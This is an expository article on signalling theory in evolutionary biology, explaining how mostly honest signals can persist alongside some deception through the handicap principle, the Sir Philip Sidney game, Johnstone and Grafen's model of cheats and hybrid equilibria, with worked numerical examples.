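# Stable equilibria in which signals are mostly honest but sometimes deceptive

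## What stops lying from destroying a signal?

A nestling bird begs by calling and gaping at a parent that has returned with food. Biologists call this a signal, meaning a behaviour or trait that evolved because it carries information to another animal and changes what that animal does. The chick is the signaller, and the parent is the receiver, which must decide whom to feed without knowing how hungry each chick is. Signalling theory, developed in both biology and economics, is the study of when such exchanges can last. Most of it concerns honest signals, but a smaller part concerns whether honest and deceptive signals can persist together.

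Deception here does not require intent. In *Honest Signaling*, a survey of the field, Hurd (2010) counts a signal as deceptive if it draws a response that benefits the signaller but would have suited the receiver only if the signaller had been in a different state. For example, a chick deceives its parent if it has eaten enough but still begs and gets a worm.

Suppose parents feed every chick that begs. Even a full chick grows a little faster with one more worm, so chicks that beg all the time do better than chicks that beg only when hungry. Over the generations, constant begging becomes common. Once every chick begs constantly, a parent learns nothing from a call. Parents then lose nothing by ignoring the calls, and begging no longer works as a signal. The same reasoning applies to rivals who all threaten as if they were strong and suitors who all display as if they were healthy.

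Until the 1970s, most students of animal behaviour assumed that both sides gained from clear signals, so they did not see lying as a problem. Once they did, some rejected the idea that signals convey information. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described signals as attempts at manipulation, which receivers increasingly resist. Peter Caryl reviewed the threat displays of birds in 1979 and found that few of them preceded an attack more than half the time. But animals still respond to signals, and Hurd notes that later reviewers found that threat displays do predict escalation, if only weakly.

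### Conflict, stability and kinds of equilibrium

The temptation to lie comes from a conflict of interest, which exists when the signaller, in some states, wants a response that the receiver would refuse if it knew the state. A hungry chick and its parent have no conflict, since both do better if the chick eats. But a full chick would still like the worm, which its parent would rather eat or give to a sibling.

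Biologists test whether a behaviour can last by asking whether it is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), one that no rare alternative can spread against once nearly everyone uses it. If calling does chicks no harm and parents feed every chick that begs, "beg only when hungry" fails this test, because a rare chick that always begs gets extra meals. The best strategy for chicks depends on what parents do, and vice versa, so the test applies to a pair of strategies. The pair is an equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

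The value of a lie also depends on how many others are lying. Suppose 50 of 100 chicks are hungry, and a parent benefits from answering a call only if at least 60% of callers are hungry. If all the hungry chicks and ten of the full ones call, 83% of callers are hungry and parents should respond. If 33 full chicks call, only 60% of callers are hungry. If any more do, parents do better to ignore the calls, and a false call then gains nothing. Biologists call it negative frequency dependence when a behaviour becomes less beneficial as it becomes more common. It could stop lying from spreading before the signal is destroyed, leaving a stable mixture of honest and false calls.

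If a fifth of full chicks beg, every chick might be following a mixed strategy, begging on a random one in five of the occasions when it is full. Alternatively, the population might be polymorphic, with a fifth of chicks always begging and the rest never begging when full. A parent that hears a call from an unfamiliar chick faces the same odds of being deceived in both cases. The difference matters to a parent that can remember individuals, because only the polymorphic population has a fixed set of liars to learn about.

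Equilibria differ in how much the receiver learns. In a separating equilibrium, different states always go with different signals. For example, hungry chicks call and full ones stay quiet, so the parent can tell which are hungry. In a pooling equilibrium, all chicks do the same thing, such as staying silent, and the parent has to decide whether to feed them based on their average hunger. Everything in between is semi-separating. This includes the case where a fifth of full chicks beg, but also cases without lying. For example, starving and slightly hungry chicks might give the same call while full ones give none, so the call is truthful but doesn't tell the parent how hungry a chick is.

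### The handicap principle

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that signals are honest because they are burdensome, and too burdensome for those who would lie. His main examples were ornaments such as the peacock's train, which he saw as a hindrance to survival and, as Penn and Számadó recount in *The Handicap Principle* (2019), "a kind of test imposed on the individual". On this view, a male that has lived to breed despite a huge train must be of high quality, so a female can trust the train as a signal.

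Most theorists were not persuaded by Zahavi's idea, and the first mathematical models failed to support it. John Maynard Smith, who did much to bring game theory into biology, objected that a choosy female's sons would inherit their father's burden as well as his quality. Dawkins remarked that by this logic selection ought to produce males with one leg and one eye.

Opinion changed with *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990), which modelled signallers that choose how strongly to signal. The paper is mainly about females judging males, but it also applies the model to nestlings whose parents want to feed the chicks that are growing best. Each chick has a true state *q*, hidden from the parent, and begs with a visible energy *a*. The parent uses *a* to form an estimate *p* of the chick's state. The chick's fitness falls as *a* rises and grows as *p* rises, and the parent loses whenever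 *p* differs from *q*. The most important condition is that the better a chick's true state, the less fitness it loses by begging a little harder, relative to what it gains from a slightly higher estimate.

Given that condition, Grafen proved that a stable pair of strategies exists in which *p* equals *q* for every signaller. He also argued the converse. Receivers will heed a signal only if it is a guide to the true state, and selection will then adjust their estimates until they are right. Signallers must have no reason to exaggerate further, so the extra cost of exaggerating must cancel the extra gain. Since better signallers exaggerate further before reaching that point, the extra cost must be lower for them.

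One of his worked examples shows how much survival males can lose by advertising. A male begins with a chance of survival *q*, and advertising at level *a* reduces it to *q* raised to the power *a*, where level 1 is the minimum. Going from level 1 to level 2 lowers a 0.8 chance to 0.64, a loss of a fifth, and a 0.2 chance to 0.04, a loss of four-fifths. If females choose roughly the best of four males, the 0.8 male ends up advertising at nearly level 7, and his chance of survival drops to about 0.21, hardly above that of the 0.2 male, who advertises at the minimum. Females judge every male correctly, but the advertising that makes this possible removes almost all of the best males' survival advantage, which they make up for in matings.

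Grafen concluded that any character that signals quality "must be a handicap". Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi, Dawkins withdrew his scepticism, and the handicap principle became the textbook explanation of why lying doesn't destroy signals.

### What deters a liar

The textbook answer ran two costs together. One is the cost that honest signallers pay, and the other is the cost that a liar would pay. Hurd (1995), in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, separated them by cutting the problem down to its smallest form. A signaller is in a high or a low state and sends one of two signals, and the receiver accepts or refuses. Every signaller wants acceptance, worth *V*, while the receiver wants to accept only the high ones. Let the signal that wins acceptance cost an extra *C*<sub>H</sub> to a signaller in the high state and *C*<sub>L</sub> to one in the low state. Honesty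 is then stable when

*C*<sub>L</sub> > *V* > *C*<sub>H</sub>.

Signalling can be honest even if *C*<sub>H</sub>, the cost of an honest signal, is zero. If *V* is 10 and the signal costs low signallers 12 and high signallers nothing, a liar would lose 2, so nobody lies. If the costs are instead 9 and 5, the system collapses even though honest signallers bear a cost, because a liar gains 1. A cost to honest signallers is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Hurd even allowed *C*<sub>H</sub> to be negative, as it might be for an insect-eating bird whose long tail attracts mates and also helps it fly, though he granted that one could dispute whether such a tail is a signal.

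Hurd thought honesty without signalling costs was unlikely where states and signals vary by degrees, as hunger and begging do. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that it is possible there too. In their simplest example, an animal can claim any quality up to its true one without penalty but dies if it claims more, so every animal claims exactly its true quality. A penalty that abrupt is unlikely in nature, but a smooth one also works if it rises steeply enough just above the animal's true quality. They constructed such penalties for Grafen's model and for a well-known model of begging.

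Often the steep penalty comes from receivers. Male sparrows wear black throat patches that rivals read as a mark of fighting ability. The patch takes very little to produce, but other sparrows attack a bird whose patch overstates its strength. Lachmann and colleagues contrast this with the peahen, who cannot check a male's genetic quality before she mates and cannot punish him afterwards, so that the train itself has to carry the cost. A signal like the throat patch, which costs almost nothing to make and stays honest, if it does, through the way receivers react, is a conventional signal. (A third type, the index, is one that physics makes hard to fake: a small toad cannot croak as deeply as a large one.)

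Honest signals can still be costly. If the main cost of begging is that the noise attracts predators, hungry and full chicks run the same risk, and Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest begging must then be costly. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, likewise found that the old prediction of costly begging holds only if the cost of a call does not depend on the chick's condition. Little measured evidence supports that prediction. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, cite evidence that nestlings spend little energy on begging.

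Liars also don't have to face higher costs than honest signallers. A worm benefits a starving chick more than a full one, so a call with the same cost for both can be worth making only for the starving chick. Lying is deterred when its cost exceeds its benefit. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) generalise this in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proving that the cost to honest signallers at equilibrium has no bearing on whether the equilibrium is stable. Penn and Számadó want biologists to drop the handicap principle. Hurd cares less about the label than about how well each model fits real signals, which seems the more useful dispute now that the mathematics is settled.

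### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Much of the later argument uses one model, the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith published in 1991. He named it after the English soldier who, lying wounded at Zutphen, is supposed to have given his water to a comrade with the words "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine". Bergstrom and Lachmann's *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* sets out the rules in full.

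A donor holds an indivisible resource that both it and a relative, the beneficiary, could use. Chance decides whether the beneficiary is needy or healthy. The beneficiary knows its own condition, but the donor knows only how common need is. The beneficiary then either stays silent, which has no cost, or sends a signal, which has a fixed cost *c* whether or not it works. The donor sees which it did, then gives the resource away or keeps it.

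The payoffs are chances of survival. Whoever gets the resource is sure to survive, unless signalling lowers its chance. Giving up the resource lowers the donor's chance by *d*. Going without it lowers the beneficiary's chance by *a* if the beneficiary is needy and by a smaller amount, *b*, if it is healthy. Because the two are kin, each one's payoff also includes the other's chance of survival multiplied by their relatedness, *k*, which is normally one half between parent and chick.

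Suppose, for illustration, that a needy chick gains 0.6 from being fed (*a*), a healthy chick gains 0.2 (*b*), and the parent loses 0.2 by giving up the food (*d*). A parent that feeds a needy chick gets back half of 0.6, which is more than it loses. If it feeds a healthy chick, it gets back only half of 0.2, so it would rather keep the food. But the healthy chick wants to be fed, because it would gain 0.2 and lose only half of 0.2 through its parent. If *b* were 0.05, the conflict would disappear, because the healthy chick would lose more through its parent than it gained. Maynard Smith recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he had not thought about such cases, in which even a free signal is reliable, until he built the model.

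Maynard Smith designed the game to show honest signalling at work, and for some parameter values it has an equilibrium in which only needy beneficiaries signal and donors give only to those that do. But he missed that, for many values, it is also stable for the beneficiary never to signal and the donor always to give, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) stress in *Maynard Smith revisited*. Bergstrom and Lachmann had already found that whenever costly honest signalling is stable, some equilibrium without signalling is too, and that the donor and beneficiary, who are relatives, can both be better off in it.

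### Equilibria that are honest only in part

Finding one equilibrium, then, does not rule out others, whether they involve silence or partial honesty. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, point out that modellers of the handicap principle looked only for the conditions that sustain perfect honesty. Although the corrections by Hurd and by Lachmann and colleagues changed the account of which signallers lose fitness by signalling, every signal in their equilibria was still true. But when signalling reduces fitness too little to sustain full honesty, the Sir Philip Sidney game can have a hybrid equilibrium, in which some healthy beneficiaries signal and donors sometimes refuse.

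Grafen recognised in 1990 that a signal could survive some deception. The signallers in his model were all honest because he had assumed a simple link between a male's quality and the burden of advertising, so each level of advertising came from only one type of male. If two types send the same signal, the receiver has to treat them alike, and one type benefits from the confusion. Grafen suggested adding a second group of males who find advertising unusually easy for their quality. These males would exaggerate their quality and females would discount the signal accordingly, but females would keep responding to it as long as such males did not become too common. On this view, signals need only be honest "on average" for the system to be stable. Three years later, he and Rufus Johnstone turned the suggestion into a formal model with a minority of cheats.

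## How can a minority of habitual liars persist among honest signallers?

Johnstone and Grafen (1993), in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle*, added cheats to the Sir Philip Sidney game. The cheats are less closely related to the donor than other beneficiaries are and lose less fitness by signalling, so they gain from making false requests. Donors cannot tell which beneficiaries are cheats. Hamblin and Hurd (2009), in *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling*, rank the paper among the most cited on dishonest signalling, but populations in their simulations seldom evolved to its equilibrium from a random start.

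### Two classes of beneficiary

The game has the same outline, with water as the resource. A thirsty beneficiary dies without water, and one that is not thirsty survives without it with probability *S*<sub>B</sub>. A donor that gives the water away survives with probability *S*<sub>D</sub>.

Johnstone and Grafen add two classes of beneficiary, class 1 and class 2, which are also assigned by chance. The classes differ in their relatedness to the donor, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, and in their signalling costs, *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>. Costs are proportional, so a signal with a cost of 0.4 cuts the beneficiary's chance of survival by 40%. The donor knows how common each class is, but in any one encounter it sees only whether the beneficiary signals.

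At the equilibrium, class 1 signals only when thirsty, class 2 always signals, and the donor gives to whoever signals. The original paper did not print a full payoff table, so Hamblin (2007) reconstructed one in *Exploring the dynamics of biological game theory models with genetic algorithms*. The examples below use *r*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5, *r*<sub>2</sub> = 0.2, *t*<sub>1</sub> = 0.4, *t*<sub>2</sub> = 0.1 and 0.8 for both survival chances.

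If a thirsty beneficiary in class 1 signals, it gets the water and survives with probability 0.6. Its donor survives with probability 0.8, and the donor's survival counts for half because of their relatedness, so the beneficiary's payoff is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. If the beneficiary stays silent, it dies and the donor is sure to survive, for a payoff of 0.5. It should therefore signal. Comparisons like this give five conditions, all of which must hold for the equilibrium to be stable.

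| Condition | With these numbers | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − *t*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>1</sub>*S*<sub>D</sub> > *r*<sub>1</sub> | 1.0 > 0.5 | Thirsty members of class 1 staying silent |
| *S*<sub>B</sub> + *r*<sub>1</sub> > 1 − *t*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>1</sub>*S*<sub>D</sub> | 1.3 > 1.0 | Class 1 signalling when it is not thirsty |
| 1 − *t*<sub>2</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>*S*<sub>D</sub> > *S*<sub>B</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> | 1.06 > 1.0 | Class 2 turning honest |
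| 1 + *r*<sub>1</sub>*S*<sub>B</sub> > *S*<sub>D</sub> + *r*<sub>1</sub> | 1.4 > 1.3 | Donors giving to silent beneficiaries |
| *qA* + (1 − *q*)*B* > 0 | 0.046 > 0 | Donors refusing those that signal |

In the last condition, *q* is the share of beneficiaries in class 1. If *P* is the chance that a beneficiary is thirsty, the other two terms are

*A* = *P*[*S*<sub>D</sub> − 1 + *r*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *t*<sub>1</sub>)]

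*B* = *S*<sub>D</sub> − 1 + *r*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *t*<sub>2</sub>)[1 − *S*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *P*)].

*A* is the donor's gain from answering signals instead of refusing them, per member of class 1 it meets, and *B* is the same for class 2. (Hamblin prints the last bracket of *B* with the opposite sign, but the payoffs require the sign used here.) With *P* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.9, *A* is 0.06 and *B* is −0.0776. Donors lose by answering class 2, but class 1 is common enough to offset the loss.

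The third condition is unusual because it requires some signallers to lie. A beneficiary that is not thirsty gains 0.2 from the water and loses *r* × 0.2 through the harm to its donor. Lying is worthwhile if the signal costs less than the difference, which is 0.1 for class 1 and 0.16 for class 2. The signal's cost is 0.4 for class 1 (*t*<sub>1</sub>) and 0.1 for class 2 (*t*<sub>2</sub>), so only class 2 lies. Thirsty members of class 2 need no separate condition, because a beneficiary that signals when it could survive without water would also signal when it could not.

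Johnstone and Grafen's example fails this third condition. Hamblin found that the equilibrium is not stable at their value of *t*<sub>2</sub>, 0.3, because a member of class 2 that is not thirsty gets 0.86 by signalling and 1.0 by staying silent. Lowering *t*<sub>2</sub> to 0.1 makes the equilibrium stable. The general argument still holds, since it requires only that some set of values meet all five conditions.

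### How much lying donors will put up with

Hamblin's average payoffs imply that 90% of beneficiaries are in class 1 and that 60% of each class are thirsty. So in 100 encounters, the 54 thirsty members of class 1 signal, as do all ten members of class 2, including four that are not thirsty. Four of the 64 signals, or one in 16, are therefore false.

In that count, a signal is true whenever the beneficiary is thirsty. But donors also lose by giving water to thirsty members of class 2, because they are distant relatives. The donor's payoff is 0.98 if it gives and 1 if it refuses. If a signal counts as deceptive whenever a donor with full knowledge of the beneficiary would have refused, all ten signals from class 2 are deceptive, which is nearly one in six of all signals. Hurd and Magnus Enquist have criticised any use of "honest" and "dishonest" for this equilibrium.

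Donors nevertheless do better by responding to the signal. A donor that gives only to those that signal earns 1.196 on average, compared with 1.16 if it always gave and 1.15 if it never gave. The signal is therefore honest on average, which Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, define as carrying enough information, often enough, for the receiver to be better off assessing the signal than ignoring it. They concede that this would be hard to check in practice. Female frogs, for example, may judge a male's size by the pitch of his call, but pitch and size are often only weakly correlated, and a biologist would have to show that females still gain by listening.

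Grafen compared cheats to a tax on the meaning of a signal. A donor gains 0.1 by answering a thirsty member of class 1, but cheats lower the average gain from answering a signal to 0.072, which amounts to a tax of 28%.

The tax rises as class 2 becomes more common. Donors break even when

*q* = 0.0776 / (0.06 + 0.0776) = 0.564.

If class 1 makes up less than about 56% of beneficiaries, donors do better to refuse everyone, and the equilibrium disappears. At that threshold, 77 of every 100 beneficiaries signal and 17 of those signallers are not thirsty, so about 23% of signals are false. More than half of all signals come from class 2. Donors can still break even because most members of class 2 are thirsty, and a donor loses only 0.02 by answering a thirsty one, compared with 0.164 by answering one that is not.

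The ceiling therefore depends on how common thirst is. If 30% of beneficiaries are thirsty and the other values stay the same, class 2 can make up at most 20% of the population, but up to 32% of signals can be false. If 90% are thirsty, class 2 can make up as much as 72% of the population, but at most 7% of signals can be false. Habitual liars can be a majority if more than about two-thirds of their signals are true.

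Lowering the cost of honest signals also leaves room for more liars in this example. Class 1 would stay honest at any cost above 0.1, so its cost of 0.4 is much higher than it needs to be, and the excess reduces the survival of the relatives that donors are trying to save. If signalling cost both classes 0.13, a donor would gain 0.235 by answering a thirsty member of class 1, and the signal could last with class 1 making up only 37% of beneficiaries.

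### Why selection does not remove the liars

In the begging example at the start, the number of full chicks that begged rose until parents were on the point of ignoring the calls, so it depended on how much chicks gained by lying. In Johnstone and Grafen's model, the number of liars depends on the size of class 2, which the modeller chooses. A member of class 2 gains 0.06 by lying whether the class makes up 1% or 40% of beneficiaries. If class 2 grows past the ceiling, donors refuse all signallers and a lie loses 0.08. Negative frequency dependence here limits the number of liars but does not push it towards any particular level below the limit.

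In Hamblin's simulations, every individual inherits a complete set of instructions for acting as a donor, as a beneficiary in class 1 and as a beneficiary in class 2. At the equilibrium everyone carries the same instructions and chance decides which part applies, so the liars are not a separate inherited type that selection could eliminate. A mutant that stayed honest in class 2 would get 1.0 instead of 1.06 whenever it was not thirsty, and one that lied in class 1 would get 1.0 instead of 1.3. Members of class 2 average 1.06, compared with 1.12 for class 1, but the class does not shrink because nobody inherits membership of it.

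The arrangement also depends on donors being unable to recognise class 2. If they could, they would refuse its members every time, including those about to die of thirst. A thirsty member of class 2 has a payoff of 1.06 when it passes for class 1, but would have only 0.2 if it got no water and did not signal. Class 2 therefore gets most of the benefit of being hidden when its signals are true, because a thirsty member gains 0.86 and a liar gains only 0.06.

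Habitual liars find it harder to hide if the same animals meet repeatedly. Members of class 2 always signal, while members of class 1 signal only 60% of the time. Suppose a beneficiary has signalled in each of ten encounters, and its thirst in each was independent of the others. The chance that it belongs to class 1 is then about 5%, down from 90% before the first encounter. A donor with a good memory could refuse it from then on. The model leaves out this possibility by treating every encounter as the first, which suits strangers better than a parent that visits the same nest all day.

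### Where hidden classes could come from

Johnstone and Grafen gave their two classes different relatedness and different signalling costs, but either difference alone could be enough to make one class lie while the other stays honest. If signalling cost everyone 0.13, class 2 would lie because the cost is below its threshold of 0.16, and class 1 would not because the cost is above its threshold of 0.1. If both classes had a relatedness of 0.5 to the donor, class 2 would lie if its signal cost less than 0.1, while class 1 would stay honest with a signal cost of 0.4.

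Another problem is that differences in signalling cost may not last if they are inherited. A thirsty beneficiary in class 1 gets 1.0 if signalling costs it 0.4 and 1.3 if it costs 0.1, so a gene that lowered this cost would tend to spread, and the honest majority would shrink. The classes can last only if the lower cost comes from something that offspring do not inherit, such as age or a lucky start in life, or brings a disadvantage elsewhere. Differences in relatedness avoid this problem because they depend on who an animal's parents are. For example, a chick whose father is a neighbouring male is unrelated to the male that feeds it, but its own offspring will not necessarily be in the same position.

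Brood parasites, birds that lay their eggs in other species' nests, provide the clearest difference in relatedness. Unlike common cuckoo chicks, cowbird chicks grow up with the host's young, so host parents have to divide food between their own young and an unrelated chick (Lichtenstein and Dearborn, 2002). Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) cite several studies in which parasitic nestlings begged more intensely than host nestlings, and a comparison across species by Briskie and colleagues, who found stronger begging where nestmates were less closely related. Both results fit the idea that a chick begs harder when taking food from its nestmates does less harm to its own relatives.

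In the model, an unrelated beneficiary (*r*<sub>2</sub> = 0) will lie if its signal costs less than 0.2, and donors lose 0.2 each time they answer it. If the other values stay the same, donors keep answering as long as no more than 23% of beneficiaries are parasites. At that limit, 13% of signals are false. This is only a rough guide to real nests, where several chicks compete for each meal.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks. A parasitic chick may beg harder because it needs more food, in which case its begging is honest. Briskie and colleagues compared species by how closely nestmates are related, while the model is about chicks within one population that differ in relatedness to the parent. Lichtenstein and Dearborn also note that cowbird chicks often look or behave differently from the host's young. Cowbirds fit the model fairly well if parents cannot or do not use those differences,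 but if parents can use them, class 2 is no longer hidden.

The classes can also be different species. Grafen's example was Batesian mimicry, in which edible prey resemble prey that taste bad. Predators avoid brightly coloured prey because most of it is unpalatable, so a bright edible insect benefits from a false signal. Not every edible species becomes bright, because other predators may be undeterred by the colours and find bright prey more easily. The species that become bright are those for which this danger matters least. Predators continue to avoid bright prey as long as most of these species are unpalatable and the edible mimics are exceptions.

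Grafen thought such exceptions were more likely among species than among individuals of one species. Species differ in how they live, so a bright colour lowers fitness more in some species than in others, for reasons unrelated to how they taste. These differences are also much harder to erase than a similar difference between two begging chicks, because a gene that spreads in one species does not spread to another. On this argument, mimicry is a stronger example than begging of cheats that persist, although it is less like the game that Johnstone and Grafen analysed.

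Johnstone and Grafen concluded that "the ideal of perfect honesty will almost never be met". Their model shows that hidden differences between signallers can sustain lying, but how rare perfect honesty is depends on how common such differences are and how large they have to be. For signals that vary by degrees, such as advertising in Grafen's model, even small differences may be enough, because a slightly lower cost leads to a slightly stronger signal. An all-or-nothing signal is less sensitive to them. At the original value of *t*<sub>2</sub> = 0.3, class 2 is still less closely related to the donor than class 1 and has a lower signalling cost, but its members do best to signal only when thirsty. With 90% of beneficiaries in class 1 and 60% thirsty, donors do best to respond to signals, and a population in which nobody lies about thirst is stable.

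## How do cheap signals stay partly honest?

In Johnstone and Grafen's model, the liars differ from other beneficiaries in how closely they are related to the donor and how much fitness they lose by signalling. But lying can also persist among chicks that are alike in both respects, even when the loss is too small to deter a healthy chick from calling. In the resulting hybrid equilibrium, some healthy chicks call and parents answer only some of the calls.

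Kane and Zollman describe the hybrid in the ordinary Sir Philip Sidney game. Food is worth *a* to a needy chick and *b* to a healthy one. Giving it away lowers the parent's payoff by *d*, and calling lowers the chick's payoff by a fixed amount *c*. The parent and chick have relatedness *k*, and the chick is needy with probability *p*. The example below uses *k* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.5, *d* = 0.4, *c* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5.

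### How trust and lying hold each other in check

The hybrid exists only if parents want to feed needy chicks but not healthy ones:

*a* > *d*/*k* > *b*.

Here *d*/*k* is 0.8, which lies between 0.9 and 0.5. Healthy chicks must also want to lie if parents believe every call:

*b* > *c* + *kd*.

A healthy chick gains 0.5 from the food, which is more than the 0.1 it pays for the call plus the 0.2 it loses through its parent. Finally, a parent that knows nothing about a chick's condition must prefer to keep the food:

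*d* > *k*(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The average chick gains 0.7 from food, and half of that, 0.35, is less than the 0.4 the parent would lose. If this condition failed, parents would keep answering even when every chick called, and nothing would limit lying.

Under these conditions, no simple pattern of calling and answering can last. Suppose that only needy chicks call. A parent gains 0.05 by answering, so parents come to answer every call. Healthy chicks can then gain 0.2 by calling, so they start to call too. Once they all do, half of the callers are healthy. Parents lose 0.15 by feeding a healthy chick and gain only 0.05 by feeding a needy one, so they do better to refuse. But when parents refuse, a chick that calls loses 0.1, so healthy chicks do better to stay quiet. If needy chicks are still calling, calls are honest again and parents do better to answer them.

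Kane and Zollman compare this to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have done better by showing the other side. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, each using odds that leave the other with nothing to gain by switching.

The odds for chicks and parents follow from the same idea. Let *x* be the share of calls that come from needy chicks. A parent that answers a call loses *d* and gets back *k* times what the average caller gains. It breaks even when *d* = *k*[*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*], which gives

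*x* = (*d* − *kb*) / (*k*(*a* − *b*)) = 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75.

Now let *q* be the chance that a parent answers a call. If the parent answers, a healthy caller gains *b* and loses *kd* through its parent. It pays *c* in either case, so it breaks even when *q*(*b* − *kd*) = *c*, which gives

*q* = *c* / (*b* − *kd*) = 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3.

At the equilibrium, three calls in four are true and parents answer one call in three. Out of 100 chicks, all 50 needy ones call. For them to make up three-quarters of callers, about 17 of the 50 healthy chicks must call too, so a third of healthy chicks lie. In general, the share of healthy chicks that lie is *p*(1 − *x*) / ((1 − *p*)*x*), where *p* is the share of chicks that are needy and *x* is the share of calls that are true.

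Needy chicks always do better by calling here. They gain more from food than healthy chicks do, so when the chance of being fed makes calling and silence equally good for a healthy chick, a needy chick is better off calling, here by 0.13. Silent chicks are therefore always healthy, and parents never feed them. Kane and Zollman report an earlier proof by Simon Huttegger and Zollman that the hybrid remains an equilibrium when chicks and parents can use any of the game's other strategies.

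In Johnstone and Grafen's model, negative frequency dependence only limited the number of liars, but here it also raises that number when it is too low. If more than a third of healthy chicks lie, parents lose by answering and start to answer less often, until lying no longer benefits the chicks. If fewer lie, parents gain by answering, and lying benefits the chicks again. These responses can overshoot. In simulations with random variation, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2024), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, found that evolution drew populations towards the hybrid equilibrium but that they often swung widely around it.

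### What determines the rate of lying

The cost of a call does not appear in the formula for *x* because the share of false calls depends on when parents break even, and the chick has already incurred that cost when its parent decides whether to answer. (The chick's gains, *a* and *b*, do appear, but only because the parent benefits when its chick survives.) The level of trust, *q*, depends on when a healthy chick breaks even, so a higher cost makes parents more responsive without making chicks more honest. This holds until the cost reaches *b* − *kd*, which is 0.3 in the example. Above that, healthy chicks have no reason to lie, and full honesty is stable.

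| Cost of a call | Calls that are true | Calls that parents answer | Needy chick's gain from calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75% | 3% | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 75% | 33% | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 67% | 0.27 |
| 0.29 | 75% | 97% | 0.39 |
| 0.35 | 100% | 100% | 0.35 |

Lying disappears abruptly as the cost of calling rises. A quarter of calls are false at a cost of 0.29, and none are at 0.35. A biologist who found that begging had a low cost could infer from this model that some calls were false, but not how many. The biologist could use the cost to predict how often parents respond.

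The table also shows that needy chicks benefit from a more costly call as long as the population is at the hybrid equilibrium, because parents answer so much more often that the extra meals outweigh the extra cost. Once full honesty is possible, parents answer every call, so any further cost only harms the chick.

At the other extreme, very cheap calls are still true three times in four, but parents hardly ever act on them. If calling were free, healthy chicks could break even only if parents never answered. Kane and Zollman note that as the cost approaches zero, the hybrid moves towards the pooling equilibrium, in which parents never give. So a cheap signal can still work to some extent in this game, as long as it has some cost.

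The share of false calls doesn't depend on how common need is either, although the share of healthy chicks that lie does. If 20% of chicks are needy, only one in 12 healthy chicks calls, and if 60% are needy, half of the healthy ones call. In both cases a quarter of calls are false, because parents break even at that level. Once 75% or more are needy, no more than a quarter of calls would be false even if every chick called, so the hybrid equilibrium disappears.

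Full honesty and the hybrid can both be equilibria of the same game if chicks have an expensive call and a cheap one. Kane and Zollman analyse such a game, in which one call costs more than *b* − *kd* and the other costs less. At the honest equilibrium, needy chicks use the expensive call and no chick uses the cheap one. At the hybrid, chicks use only the cheap call. In most of their simulations, more starting populations evolved to the hybrid than to full honesty.

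They also found an equilibrium that uses both calls. Needy chicks sometimes make the expensive call and sometimes the cheap one, while healthy chicks sometimes make the cheap call and sometimes stay silent. This requires a single rate of answering cheap calls that leaves both needy and healthy chicks indifferent between their two options. With the values used here, such a rate exists only if the expensive call costs exactly 0.567, so Kane and Zollman do not consider this equilibrium a plausible outcome of evolution.

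### Who benefits from a partly honest signal

At the hybrid equilibrium, a parent that answers every call does exactly as well as one that ignores them all. Three of every four calls are true, and a parent gains 0.05 by answering each of them, but it loses 0.15 by answering the false one. In Johnstone and Grafen's model, by contrast, donors usually gain by answering and only break even when liars are as common as they can be. Searcy and Nowicki's definition of "honest on average" requires the receiver to gain, so the hybrid narrowly fails to meet it, even though a call raises the chance that a chick is needy from 50% to 75%.

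Parents would do slightly better if no chick ever called and parents kept the food. At the hybrid equilibrium, two-thirds of chicks call, and calling lowers a chick's payoff by 0.1. Half of that loss counts against the parent's own payoff because they are related, so parents lose an average of about 0.033 per encounter. Healthy chicks are no better off than if all chicks stayed silent, so only needy chicks benefit from the signal.

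Parents still have no reason to stop answering, because a parent that ignores calls does no better than those that answer, and it still bears part of the harm from its chick's calling. If many parents did stop, healthy chicks would be worse off calling, so they would call less often, and the remaining calls would be worth answering.

### Peacocks and job applicants

The hybrid does not depend on kinship or begging. Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013), in *Between cheap and costly signals*, argue that an account based on partly honest communication is at least as plausible as the traditional one and does not require signals with a significant cost. Kane and Zollman cite the paper for the finding that hybrids are a general feature of several games in which the signaller's and receiver's interests partly conflict.

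Mate choice is one of these games. In Scientific American's *Hunger Game*, Zollman explained that high-quality peacocks would always grow long tails, but only some low-quality ones would. A peahen that sees a male with a long tail "sometimes chooses to mate with him and sometimes declines".

Hurd's game, described earlier, shows how this could work. Acceptance is worth 10 to a male, and the signal costs low-quality males 9 and high-quality males 5. Full honesty fails because low-quality males would gain 1 by signalling. But if females accept only nine signallers in ten, a low-quality male's expected benefit is 9, which equals his cost, while a high-quality male still comes out 4 ahead. Suppose 30 of 100 males are high quality, and females break even when 60% of the males they accept are high quality. At the hybrid equilibrium, all 30 high-quality males and 20 of the 70 low-quality males grow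 long tails, so 30 of the 50 long tails, or 60%, are honest.

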